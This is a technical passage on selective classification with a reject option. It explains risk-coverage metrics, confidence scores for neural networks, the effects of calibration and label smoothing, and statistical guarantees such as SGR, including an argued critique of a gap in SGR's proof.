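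Error limits do not prevent a group from getting more than its share of rejections. Lin and colleagues give the example of N1, a sleep stage that is hard to recognise but of great interest to doctors. A system with a single overall error target rejects N1 disproportionately often. Similarly, according to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), a confidence threshold rejects most often in the smallest subgroups, which tend to be the minorities that fairness methods are meant to protect.

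## Risk-coverage curves and the distance from a perfect ranking

A cost or a target fixes one threshold, and the system's owner mainly needs to know the coverage and selective risk there. Researchers who compare confidence scores usually don't know which threshold a future user will choose, so they look at all of them. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage across these thresholds, showing what El-Yaniv and Wiener called the risk-coverage trade-off. A perfect ranking would put every right answer above every wrong one. Real scores fall short of this, partly for reasons no score could overcome.

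### A curve from ten predictions

Suppose a classifier labels ten test inputs. Sorted from most to least confident, its answers are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong. Lowering the threshold past each score in turn accepts one more answer and adds a point to the curve. The last column shows the selective risk if the three wrong answers had the three lowest scores.

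| Coverage | Answer added | Selective risk | Joint error | Selective risk, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | wrong | 0.250 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 50% | right | 0.200 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 60% | right | 0.167 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 70% | wrong | 0.286 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 80% | right | 0.250 | 0.2 | 0.125 |
| 90% | right | 0.222 | 0.2 | 0.222 |
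| 100% | wrong | 0.300 | 0.3 | 0.300 |
| Average | | 0.167 | 0.12 | 0.065 |

Selective risk, unlike joint error, can fall as coverage rises, because each additional right answer dilutes the errors already made.

### One number for the whole curve

Four summaries are in common use:

- The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk, 0.167 here. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the expected selective risk when someone picks the coverage target at random, so it rewards both an accurate predictor and a good ranking.
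- The excess area is the AURC minus the best possible area at the same accuracy. Here that is 0.167 − 0.065, or 0.103 before rounding. It is supposed to reward ranking alone, but it still depends on accuracy.
- AUROC, the area under the ROC curve for telling right answers from wrong ones, is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher score. Here it is 15 out of 21, or 0.71. It rewards ranking and ignores how many answers are right.
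- The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is the average joint error, 0.12 here. It rewards accuracy and ranking.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposed the AUGRC because the AURC gives a few confident errors too much weight. For example, suppose two systems each rank ten predictions from most to least confident. System A makes errors at ranks 1 and 10, and system B makes them at ranks 4, 5 and 7. System A has the higher accuracy (80% against 70%) and the higher AUROC (0.50 against 0.48), yet its AURC is worse, at 0.303 against 0.242. Its AUGRC is better, at 0.11 against 0.17.

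The same thing happens with real networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Traub and colleagues found a method that beat a rival on accuracy and ranking but had a worse AURC. The method made 446 errors, and only four of them caused the peaks in its curve at low coverage. The photographs that led to such confident errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. In a comparison of 13 confidence scores, replacing the AURC with the AUGRC changed the top three on 5 of 6 datasets. Still, someone who plans to answer only the most confident 5% of inputs has good reason to care about those four errors.

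### The perfect-ranking bound

Let a be the predictor's accuracy at full coverage. A perfect ranking lets the system give all its right answers before any wrong one, so its selective accuracy at coverage φ is

- 1, if φ ≤ a;
- a/φ, if φ > a.

For the ten predictions, a is 0.7, so a perfect ranking has a selective accuracy of 7/8 at 80% coverage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) calls the distance between this bound and a system's selective accuracy the selective classification gap. At 70% coverage, the gap in the example is 2/7, or about 29 percentage points. The gap's average over all coverage levels is the excess area.

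The bound usually can't be achieved, because a perfect ranking requires knowing which answers are right, and x may not contain that information. In the earlier example with two normal classes, a predictor that always answers is right 84.1% of the time, so the bound on selective accuracy at 67% coverage is 100%. Chow's rule has a selective accuracy of 93.2% at that coverage. The gap of 6.8 points is due to the overlap between the classes, and no other score could reduce it.

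The size of the gap also depends on accuracy. For a predictor with accuracy a, a random score has a selective accuracy of a at every coverage level, which gives an excess area of −a ln a. This area is 0.095 at 90% accuracy and 0.25 at 70%, although the score is equally uninformative in both cases.

### Splitting the gap into causes

Rabanser and Papernot wanted to tell practitioners what to fix, so they derived an upper bound on the gap with a separate term for each cause. In a two-class problem, let η(x) be the posterior probability of class 1, and let η_f(x) be the probability that the prediction f(x) is right. With equal error costs, η_f(x) is 1 minus the conditional risk R(x). At coverage φ, they bound the measured gap by the sum of these terms:

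- Label noise: the average of 1 − max(η, 1 − η) over the answered inputs. This is the error rate that the best possible predictor would have on them.
- Approximation: the average of |η_f − η| over the answered inputs, as a measure of how far the predictor falls short of the best one.
- Ranking: the average of η_f over the share φ of inputs where it is highest, minus its average over the inputs the system actually answers.
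- Sampling: C√(log(1/δ)/n), where n is the number of test inputs, C is a constant, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
- A remainder, mainly for imperfect optimisation and for shift between the training and test data.

The approximation term is wrong as printed. When a perfect predictor answers "class 0", η is 0 and η_f is 1, so the term takes its largest possible value even though the answer is correct.

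The approximation term can also miss real mistakes, and then the bound fails. Suppose class 1 has a posterior of 0.3 at every input and the predictor always answers "class 1". Then η_f equals η, so the approximation term is 0. The ranking term is also 0, because the predictor is equally likely to be right on every input, and the noise term is 0.3. At 30% coverage, a perfect ranking would have a selective accuracy of 1, while this system has 0.3. The gap is therefore 0.7, but the three terms add up to only 0.3. Comparing η_f with max(η, 1 − η) instead of η fixes both problems.

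With that repair, the noise and approximation terms are enough on their own. At each answered input they add up to

(1 − max(η, 1 − η)) + (max(η, 1 − η) − η_f) = 1 − η_f,

which is the probability of an error. Their average is therefore the system's selective risk. The gap can never exceed the selective risk, because even a perfect ranking has a selective accuracy of at most 1, and the two are equal whenever coverage is a or less. A bad ranking raises the selective risk, so the noise and approximation terms already include its effect, and the ranking term counts it again.

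The terms are therefore an unreliable guide to what needs fixing. In the example with two normal classes, a system that rejects a third of the inputs at random has a selective accuracy of 84.1% and a gap of 15.9 points. A better score would help, since Chow's rule would remove 9.1 of those points, but the noise term is also 15.9 points and so seems to explain the whole gap. The ranking term is correctly 9.1 points, but the terms then add up to 25 points, which is more than the gap.

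An exact split needs only two parts:

gap = (perfect-ranking bound − average η_f over the best share φ) + ranking regret.

The ranking regret is Rabanser and Papernot's ranking term. The part in brackets is the gap that would remain if the score ranked inputs by the model's true chance of being right on them. Under random rejection in the example, the bracketed part is 6.8 points and the regret is 9.1 points.

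If x fully determines the label, the bracket is zero however weak the predictor is, because the bound already accounts for the predictor's accuracy. Apart from sampling error, the whole gap is then ranking regret, so a weak network can have a large gap on clean data only if its score ranks its answers badly.

In the sampling term, n should be the number of answered inputs, because selective accuracy at 10% coverage depends on only a tenth of the test inputs. A measured curve is therefore least reliable at its left end, where coverage is lowest.

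### Why recalibration leaves the curve alone

If recalibration applies a strictly increasing function to a trained classifier's scores, the order of the inputs doesn't change, so the risk-coverage curve stays the same. Recalibration can still help an owner who sets the threshold from a cost, because better calibrated scores move the system to a better point on that curve.

Some methods lose part of the order. Histogram binning gives every answer within a range of scores the same new score, so the system can no longer rank those answers against each other. Vector scaling transforms the outputs for each class separately. Rabanser and Papernot advise against both methods for selective classification, citing experiments in which they lowered AUROC. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), an earlier doctoral thesis with another version of the same analysis, lists vector scaling and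 a related binning method among the ways to improve a ranking.

Temperature scaling, the most common method, is a partial exception. A neural network computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before this step. This doesn't change the predicted label. With two classes, it doesn't change the ranking of inputs by confidence either, because each confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits.

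With three or more classes the order can change, as an example from Rabanser and Papernot shows:

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

In the upper row, two labels score moderately below the top label, while in the lower row one label scores very close to the top and the other far below it. Raising T gives more weight to labels well below the top. This reduces confidence less in the lower row, which has only one such label, so the two inputs swap places in the ranking.

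Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures. That doesn't follow, because the order can stay reversed after the confidences cross. In this example, they cross at a temperature of about 1.7, and the order stays reversed at every higher temperature. Finding out how much temperature scaling changes a ranking in practice requires experiments.

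### Calibration and ranking on CIFAR-100

Rabanser and Papernot tested four methods on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, using a small convolutional network and two larger ones, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-50. The baseline score was the largest softmax probability. The other three methods were temperature scaling, self-adaptive training (which changes the training labels of doubtful examples) and an ensemble that averages five separately trained networks.

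They measured calibration by sorting the answers into bins by confidence and averaging the difference between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Each cell below, from Rabanser's thesis, gives the area of the gap followed by this calibration error. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
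| Temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

Temperature scaling almost eliminated the small network's calibration error but reduced its gap by only 0.001. The ensemble was less well calibrated than the temperature-scaled network but had a much smaller gap. Ensembles and self-adaptive training also change the predictions themselves, so some of their advantage may come from higher accuracy.

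Rabanser and Papernot also tested whether the confidence scores had missed useful information, by training a small auxiliary network to predict the classifier's errors from its internal features. If this network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, a better ranking may be possible. On CIFAR-100, the auxiliary network's advantage grew during training for the plain and temperature-scaled classifiers but hardly changed for self-adaptive training and the ensemble. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, it grew for every method except the ensemble. The plots show only changes since the first training epoch, so the auxiliary network may have had an advantage from the start even where the line is flat.

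### Model size, label noise and shift

The larger networks in the table have much smaller gaps than the small one, and Rabanser and Papernot conclude that limited model capacity is a major cause of the gap. Their results for two sizes of Google's language model Gemma 3 suggest a simpler explanation. The models answered multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection, and the confidence score was the probability the model gave its chosen answer.

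| Model | Accuracy | Area of the gap | Area with a random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 |

The last column is −a ln a, the gap a random score would give at accuracy a. The smaller model's gap is 35% of this value, and the larger model's is 37%. The larger model's gap is smaller because it is more accurate, and by this measure its confidence ranks the answers no better than the smaller model's does. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the figure is 35% for both models.

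To study label noise, Rabanser and Papernot divided the MMLU questions by how well people and language models agreed on the answers. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the area of the gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. A random score gives an area of at most 1/e, or about 0.368, at any accuracy. On the noisiest quarter, ranking by the model's confidence therefore made the gap at most about a seventh smaller than a random ranking would. But questions on which people and models disagree may be hard as well as ambiguous, so the comparison doesn't isolate label noise. Rabanser and Papernot also used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that people had relabelled, and the curves were worst for the photographs with the most disagreement.

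To test the effect of distribution shift, they trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on copies with 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and compression. The area of the gap rose from 0.004 on clean photographs to 0.106 at the highest severity. Corruption normally lowers accuracy too, which widens the gap even if the ranking is no worse, so these two figures don't measure how much the confidence score itself deteriorated. The gap also widened on Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset, when the test images came from a hospital that had supplied no training data.

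## Confidence scores from an already trained network

A system's confidence score determines how close it comes to a perfect ranking. *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (Hasan, Abdar and colleagues, 2023) reviews 76 papers on neural networks that can reject. In most of these papers, the network is trained first and the score is then computed from its output. The simplest score is the network's largest softmax output, and scores that take more computation often fail to beat it. The clearest exception is a group of networks whose training distorts their softmax outputs. A different formula gives a much better ranking for these networks.

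### Scores from the softmax output

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) calls the largest softmax output "softmax response". It requires no extra computation because the network already produces it when classifying an input. Chow's rule implies that no score ranks inputs better if the softmax outputs equal the true posteriors and all errors are equally serious.

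Three other scores use the same outputs p₁, …, p_K:

- The margin is the largest output minus the second largest.
- The entropy, −Σ p_k ln p_k, is low when a few labels have most of the probability, so low entropy means high confidence.
- The sum of squares, Σ p_k², is 1 minus a measure of spread called the Gini index.

With two classes all four scores give the same order, because each depends only on the larger output. With three classes they can disagree:

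| Input | Softmax outputs | Largest | Margin | Entropy | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.455 |
| B | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.440 |
| C | 0.46, 0.27, 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 1.06 | 0.357 |

Softmax response ranks B first, then A, then C. Entropy and the sum of squares swap A and B, because one of A's labels has almost no probability. The margin swaps A and C, because the gap between the top two labels is larger for C than for A. If the outputs are true posteriors, both swaps are mistakes, since the top label is correct 60% of the time for B, 50% for A and 46% for C.

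Softmax response can also fail because of rounding. When the top logit is far above the rest, a computer rounds the softmax output to exactly 1, and all inputs with that score tie. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found that this happened to 82% of the outputs of a vision transformer, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 at the usual 32-bit precision. Computing the softmax in 64 bits raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95.

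### Scores from the logits

Using the logits directly avoids the rounding. But the largest logit alone is a poor score, because adding 5 to every logit raises it by 5 without changing any probability. Ordinary training depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine the overall level of the logits. The logit margin, the top logit minus the second, stays the same when every logit shifts by the same amount.

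Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, propose normalising the logits first. If z_k is the logit of class k and m is the mean of all the logits, their score is

κ(x) = max_k (z_k − m) / (Σ_j |z_j − m|^p)^(1/p).

The designer tries a few whole numbers for p and keeps the one with the lowest AURC on held-out labelled data. A large p makes the score depend mostly on the largest logits. Suppose a network has 1,000 classes. For one input, the top logit is 7 and the others are all 0. For another, the top logit is 9, the second is 8 and the rest are 0. Softmax response is 0.52 for the first input and 0.67 for the second. With p = 5, the normalised scores are 1.00 and 0.92, so the order reverses. For the first input, the other 999 labels share the remaining 0.48 of the probability, so each has only about 0.0005. If the network tends to give unlikely labels too much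 probability, the first answer is safer.

Cattelan and Silva tested these scores on 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, using ten random splits of 5,000 images for tuning and 45,000 for testing. They divided each score's excess area by that of a random score, so 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one. The table gives the results for two of the classifiers.

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
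|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Softmax margin | 0.382 | 0.190 |
| Entropy | 0.597 | 0.197 |
| Largest logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Largest logit, normalised | 0.169 | 0.202 |

On EfficientNet-V2-XL, the more accurate network, normalisation removed about 62% of the remaining excess area. It also brought selective risk down to 2% at 55% coverage, whereas softmax response never got below 5% at any coverage. On VGG16, an older network, softmax response was already the best score in the table. Cattelan and Silva found considerable gains on 58 of the 84 networks and recommend keeping softmax response for the others. Fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to choose p.

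Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compared 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers using softmax response as the confidence score. The best ViT reached 99% accuracy at 47% coverage, while EfficientNet-V2-XL had the worst AUROC. Cattelan and Silva later found that once each network has a suitable score, its accuracy almost completely determines its AURC, so much of the apparent difference between architectures came from the score.

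Galil and colleagues also found that temperature scaling usually improved the ranking, as measured by AUROC. The AUROC tended to rise for networks that received a temperature below 1 and fall for those that received one above 1. Cattelan and Silva offer an explanation. At a low temperature T, softmax response is close to 1/(1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₂)/T)), where z₁ and z₂ are the two largest logits, so it ranks inputs almost exactly as the logit margin does.

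### Why some networks have a bad softmax ranking

One cause is label smoothing, a training technique that often improves accuracy. Ordinary training gives the true label a target probability of 1. Label smoothing spreads a share α of this evenly over all the labels. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the true label's target is 0.9001 and every other label's is 0.0001.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained networks from scratch and varied only the smoothing strength, α. Smoothing consistently made the ranking worse, and more smoothing made it worse still. With a 1% limit on selective risk, all the ImageNet networks trained with smoothing had close to zero coverage. Xia and colleagues also tested on a mix of 40,000 ImageNet photographs and 50,889 sketches of the same classes. At 10% coverage, selective risk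 was 1.8% with ordinary training and 10.0% with α = 0.3.

The damage is surprising at first, because smoothing lowers every target without changing the order. A network that fitted its targets perfectly would keep the right ranking. Xia and colleagues trace the problem to inputs that the network fits less well. Compared with ordinary training, smoothing adds a downward push on the top logit of

α(1 − P_error − 1/K),

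where P_error is the probability that the prediction is wrong. The push is strongest on predictions that are likely to be right, so they lose confidence relative to the wrong ones.

As a result, among answers with the same softmax response, the wrong ones tend to have higher top logits. Normalisation gives these answers lower scores the higher their top logits are. Xia and colleagues found that normalisation repaired much of the damage in smoothed networks and made little difference to ordinary ones.

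This cannot fully explain the gain on EfficientNet-V2-XL. The logit margin does not depend on the overall level of the logits, yet it achieved 91% of the improvement that normalisation did. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from giving less weight to the many unlikely labels.

### Dropout, ensembles and checkpoints

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units in a network. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training and runs each input through the network repeatedly, typically 30 to 50 times. If the outputs vary a lot, the system treats the prediction as doubtful. The repeated runs multiply the computation needed for each prediction.

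For dropout, Geifman and El-Yaniv measured uncertainty by the variance of the predicted label's output. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, dropout and softmax response had nearly identical risk-coverage curves. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, softmax response had a selective risk of 10%, while dropout's was more than 20%. Galil and colleagues used entropy over 30 runs, and dropout again did consistently worse than softmax response.

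A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points, averages their softmax outputs and uses the largest average as the score. The score is lower when the networks predict different labels. Five networks take about five times as much compute to train and run as one. *What classifiers know what they don't?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared eight training methods and six uncertainty measures at ImageNet scale and found ensembles to be one of the two best options. As with the ensemble on CIFAR-100, some of the advantage may come from better predictions, and Cattelan and Silva cite evidence for this.

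Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, obtain several predictors from one training run by using checkpoints, copies of the network saved along the way. If T is the number of checkpoints, the version in Rabanser's thesis computes

disagreement(x) = Σ_t (t/T)^k · a_t,

where a_t is 1 if checkpoint t predicts a different label from the final network, and 0 otherwise. The exponent k gives late disagreements more weight. With ten checkpoints and k = 2, a disagreement at the ninth adds 0.81 and one at the second adds 0.04. The system rejects inputs with a high total. For regression, a_t is the distance between the two predictions.

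The method needs no change to training, but the designer must have saved the checkpoints, and every input has to go through each of them. Running it can take as much compute as running an ensemble, though training takes much less.

Rabanser motivates the method with a linear classifier trained on two overlapping bell curves. As the curves move closer together, the final classifier becomes overconfident, while the checkpoints disagree over a wide region. But overconfidence alone does not worsen the ranking, as in the earlier example with the wrong variance. Checkpoints can improve the ranking in this example only if the final decision boundary is in the wrong place, which is more likely when training is unstable.

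### A separate network that predicts correctness

Another approach trains a second network to score the first network's predictions. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) introduces one called ConfidNet, which passes the classifier's internal features through five layers to produce a score between 0 and 1. Its training target is the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. The classifier must be right when this probability is above 1/2 and wrong when it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes.

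The designer first freezes the classifier and trains the new layers to minimise the squared difference between score and target, then copies the layers that produce the features and adjusts the copy as well, so the classifier's predictions do not change. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) reports that making ConfidNet deeper does not help.

*Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) suggests that the true label's probability works better as a target than a simpler score of 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, because the probability carries more detail about each example. An accurate classifier makes few errors on its training data, so with the simpler score most examples would have a target of 1.

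With unlimited data, minimising squared error makes ConfidNet's score equal the average target for each input. If the classifier's probabilities are correct, this average is Σ p_k², the sum of squares in the table of three inputs. ConfidNet would then rank A above B, although the classifier is more likely to be right on B. A network trained on right-or-wrong targets would learn the correct order. So although ConfidNet's target can help when errors are scarce, it does not lead to the best possible ranking.

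In the original experiments, ConfidNet beat softmax response and dropout at detecting errors on every dataset, with the largest gains on small datasets and models.

### Softmax response against its rivals

Jaeger and colleagues tested scores from several research communities on the same six image datasets. The table shows some of their results for small convolutional networks, as AURC multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better). iWildCam is a set of photographs of wild animals.

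| Score | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 62.3 | 10.1 | 70.2 | 5.62 |
| Entropy | 62.7 | 10.1 | 77.0 | 5.59 |
| Largest logit | 90.2 | 10.1 | 87.6 | 6.38 |
| Softmax averaged over 50 dropout runs | 52.6 | 6.93 | 67.0 | 5.23 |
| ConfidNet | 143 | 5.04 | 72.7 | 5.32 |

ConfidNet was the best of these scores on Camelyon17, but its AURC on iWildCam was more than twice that of softmax response. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no published method beat a simple softmax baseline across a realistic range of conditions. But their softmax baselines include the dropout average, which beat plain softmax response on all four datasets in the table.

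This seems to contradict the earlier results on dropout. One likely reason is that averaging over dropout runs also changes the predictions, and higher accuracy lowers AURC. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed that ConfidNet was better than dropout at telling right answers from wrong ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but dropout still had the lower AURC on both because its predictions were more accurate. Dropout's advantage also depends on the network. With a ViT, dropout raised the AURC on iWildCam from 86 to 113.

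All these comparisons used image classifiers designed in the early 2020s or before, so the scores may rank differently on newer models. Since the best score already varies from one network to another, a designer should use held-out data to compare a few scores that take little compute.

### When the values matter

A score that ranks predictions well can still have the wrong values, which matters when the designer calculates the threshold from the rejection cost instead of tuning it on held-out data. Galil and colleagues describe a stock-market model that is right 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. If a rejection costs 0.2, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 0.8, so the system rejects everything, at an average cost of 0.2. A designer who tuned the threshold on held-out data would find that 0.5 separates right from wrong perfectly. The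 system would then answer 40% of inputs without error, and the average cost would fall to 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

Tuning the temperature for good probabilities can also leave the ranking poor. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, Cattelan and Silva found that the usual method, which fits the probabilities to the data, reduced the normalised excess area from 0.440 to 0.351. Choosing the temperature for the lowest AURC reduced it to 0.196.

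Tuning the threshold on held-out data works even with the normalised logit score, which is not a probability. But a tuned threshold suits only the cost or target the designer chose it for. If the cost of a rejection varies from case to case, for instance because fewer specialists are available at night, the system needs either a separate threshold for each cost or a calibrated score.

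## Guaranteeing an error rate on the accepted inputs

A designer who tunes the threshold on held-out data usually picks the lowest one that meets the error target on that data. That threshold often exceeds the target error rate on new inputs, because the search favours thresholds at which the sample happens to contain few errors. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) simulated this with 200 labelled examples and a 5% target. Selective risk on new data exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. A guarantee therefore needs a safety margin, which depends on the number of labelled examples and how the designer searches for the threshold.

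### The SGR algorithm

The designer starts with a trained classifier f, a confidence score κ and m labelled calibration examples that played no part in training. The designer also sets a target risk r* and a failure probability δ. The task is to choose a threshold so that

Pr(selective risk > r*) < δ,

with coverage as high as possible. The probability is over the random draw of the calibration examples. With δ = 0.001, at most one calibration sample in a thousand would lead to a threshold that misses the target.

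Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed an algorithm for this task in 2017 called selection with guaranteed risk (SGR). It is a binary search:

1. Sort the calibration examples by confidence, lowest first.
2. Use the score of the middle example as the threshold, so that the system accepts every example with at least that score.
3. Count the errors among the accepted examples and compute an upper bound b on the true selective risk. The bound may fail with probability δ/k, where k is log₂ m rounded up.
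4. If b is below r*, continue in the lower half of the range, where coverage is higher. Otherwise continue in the upper half.
5. After k steps, output the last threshold and its bound.

With 5,000 examples, k is 13. Each of the 13 bounds could fail, so SGR gives each one a thirteenth of δ.

The last threshold may have failed the test in step 4. Geifman and El-Yaniv's theorem covers the bound b, not the target r*, and they acknowledge in a footnote that b can be far from r* when the confidence score is bad. A safer version would output the lowest threshold that passed, and reject every input if none did.

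### The binomial bound

Suppose the threshold is fixed, the system accepts n calibration examples, and e of them are errors. Given n, the number of errors has a binomial distribution whose error probability is the true selective risk. The bound b is the risk at which e or fewer errors would have probability exactly δ:

Σⱼ₌₀ᵉ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ.

If the true risk were higher than b, so few errors would be even less likely. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound.

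With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, so b = 1 − δ^(1/n). At δ = 0.001, 500 error-free examples guarantee only that the risk is below 1.37%. A 1% guarantee takes 688 examples with no errors, or 920 with one error. SGR needs more because it divides δ among its steps. With 13 steps, it needs 943 error-free examples for a 1% guarantee.

Looser bounds need far more data. Zhou and Wang compared the binomial bound with Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any loss between 0 and 1. For a 10% target error rate and a failure probability of 0.0005, the binomial bound needs 73 error-free examples and Hoeffding's inequality needs 380.

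### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR with softmax response as the score and δ = 0.001. They used about 5,000 calibration images for CIFAR-10 and 25,000 for ImageNet, with test sets of the same sizes. The ImageNet row is for a ResNet-50 and top-5 error, where an answer is right if the true label is among the network's five most likely. The last column gives the bound recalculated from the published coverage and error rate on the calibration images.

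| Dataset | Target | Test coverage | Test error | Published bound | Recalculated bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% | 0.99% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% | 1.99% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% | 4.91% | 5.8% |
| ImageNet, top-5 | 2% | 59.4% | 1.89% | 2.00% | 2.3% |

Geifman and El-Yaniv highlight the last row as a 2% error rate guaranteed with probability 99.9% at almost 60% coverage. But the published bounds are lower than the formula gives. In the first row, the system accepted about 3,911 calibration images and got 31 wrong. At that coverage, SGR's bound is below 1% only if there are 17 errors or fewer. With 31 errors, a bound of 0.99% has a failure probability of about 12%, not 0.1%.

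The test error on these images was below the target in every row, but a single test set per target can't show that the failure probability is as low as one in a thousand.

### A gap in the proof

The proof treats each of the k thresholds as if the designer had fixed it in advance. For a fixed threshold, the binomial bound fails with probability at most δ/k. The union bound adds these k probabilities, so the chance that the binomial bound fails for at least one threshold is at most δ.

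One reason SGR's thresholds are not fixed in advance is that each one is the score of a calibration example. This causes almost no problem if the rank is chosen beforehand, such as the median. Given the median score, the examples above it are still independent draws from the inputs that score higher, so the bound holds if the count excludes the median example.

The second, more serious reason is that the search uses the labels to decide which threshold to test next. The second step has two possible thresholds, the third has four, and the whole search could test a threshold at almost any of the 5,000 examples. The union bound has to include every threshold the search could have tested, not only the 13 it did test. SGR allows each threshold a failure probability of δ/13, and adding this up over 5,000 thresholds gives a bound of 38% instead of 0.1%.

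The 38% is a worst case, and the guarantee on r* can hold under an extra assumption. Suppose the thresholds come from a fixed grid, and the true selective risk never rises as the threshold rises. If every test were correct, the search would follow a single path that doesn't depend on the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold on that path whose true risk is above the target fails its test. The search can then leave the path only when a threshold that meets the target fails its test. It then moves to higher thresholds, which all meet the target too. Dividing δ among the k steps is therefore enough in this case.

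Real scores may not satisfy the assumption, as the confident errors on CIFAR-10 described earlier show. If they don't, the proof doesn't establish the guarantee, although the guarantee may still hold in practice.

No correction of the proof seems to have appeared in print, and later papers treat the theorem differently:

- *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) quotes it without any caveat.
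- *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, notes that the binomial bound is for a fixed threshold but then runs the original binary search.
- *SIFT* (2026) still uses the name SGR but requires a finite set of candidate thresholds chosen beforehand, which closes the gap.

### Safe ways to search

The simplest repair is to fix a grid of N thresholds before seeing any calibration labels and test each one at level δ/N. *ShiftGuard* (2026) does this for five scoring methods, 21 thresholds per method and three calibration set sizes, or 315 combinations. With δ = 0.05, each bound is allowed a failure probability of about 0.00016. All 315 bounds then hold simultaneously with probability at least 95%, so the designer can look at them all and pick any combination whose bound meets the target.

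Zhou and Wang keep the calibration scores as candidate thresholds but divide δ by the number of examples to account for every threshold the search could reach.

Another repair is to split the data, choose a threshold on one part, and test it once on the other, using all of δ. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives proofs for both the fixed grid and the split. Splitting leaves fewer examples for the final test, and if the chosen threshold fails, the designer can't try another on the same data without dividing δ between the tests.

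The table shows how much data these choices need at δ = 0.001.

| Number of thresholds that share δ | Error-free accepted examples needed for a 1% guarantee |
|---|---|
| 1, chosen on separate data | 688 |
| 100, on a fixed grid | 1,146 |
| 5,000, one per calibration example | 1,535 |

Fixed-sequence testing allows many thresholds to be tested without dividing δ among them. It is one of the methods in *Learn then Test* (2021) by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, a general framework that treats choosing a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each threshold, the hypothesis is that the true risk exceeds the target. The p-value is the probability of seeing no more errors than were observed if the risk were exactly at the target, and a small p-value certifies the threshold.

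In fixed-sequence testing, the designer orders the thresholds beforehand, usually from strictest to loosest. Each test uses the full δ, and the procedure stops at the first failure. To certify any bad threshold, the procedure would first have to certify the earliest bad one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. This argument works even if the risk rises and falls along the sequence, but a rise may stop the procedure early.

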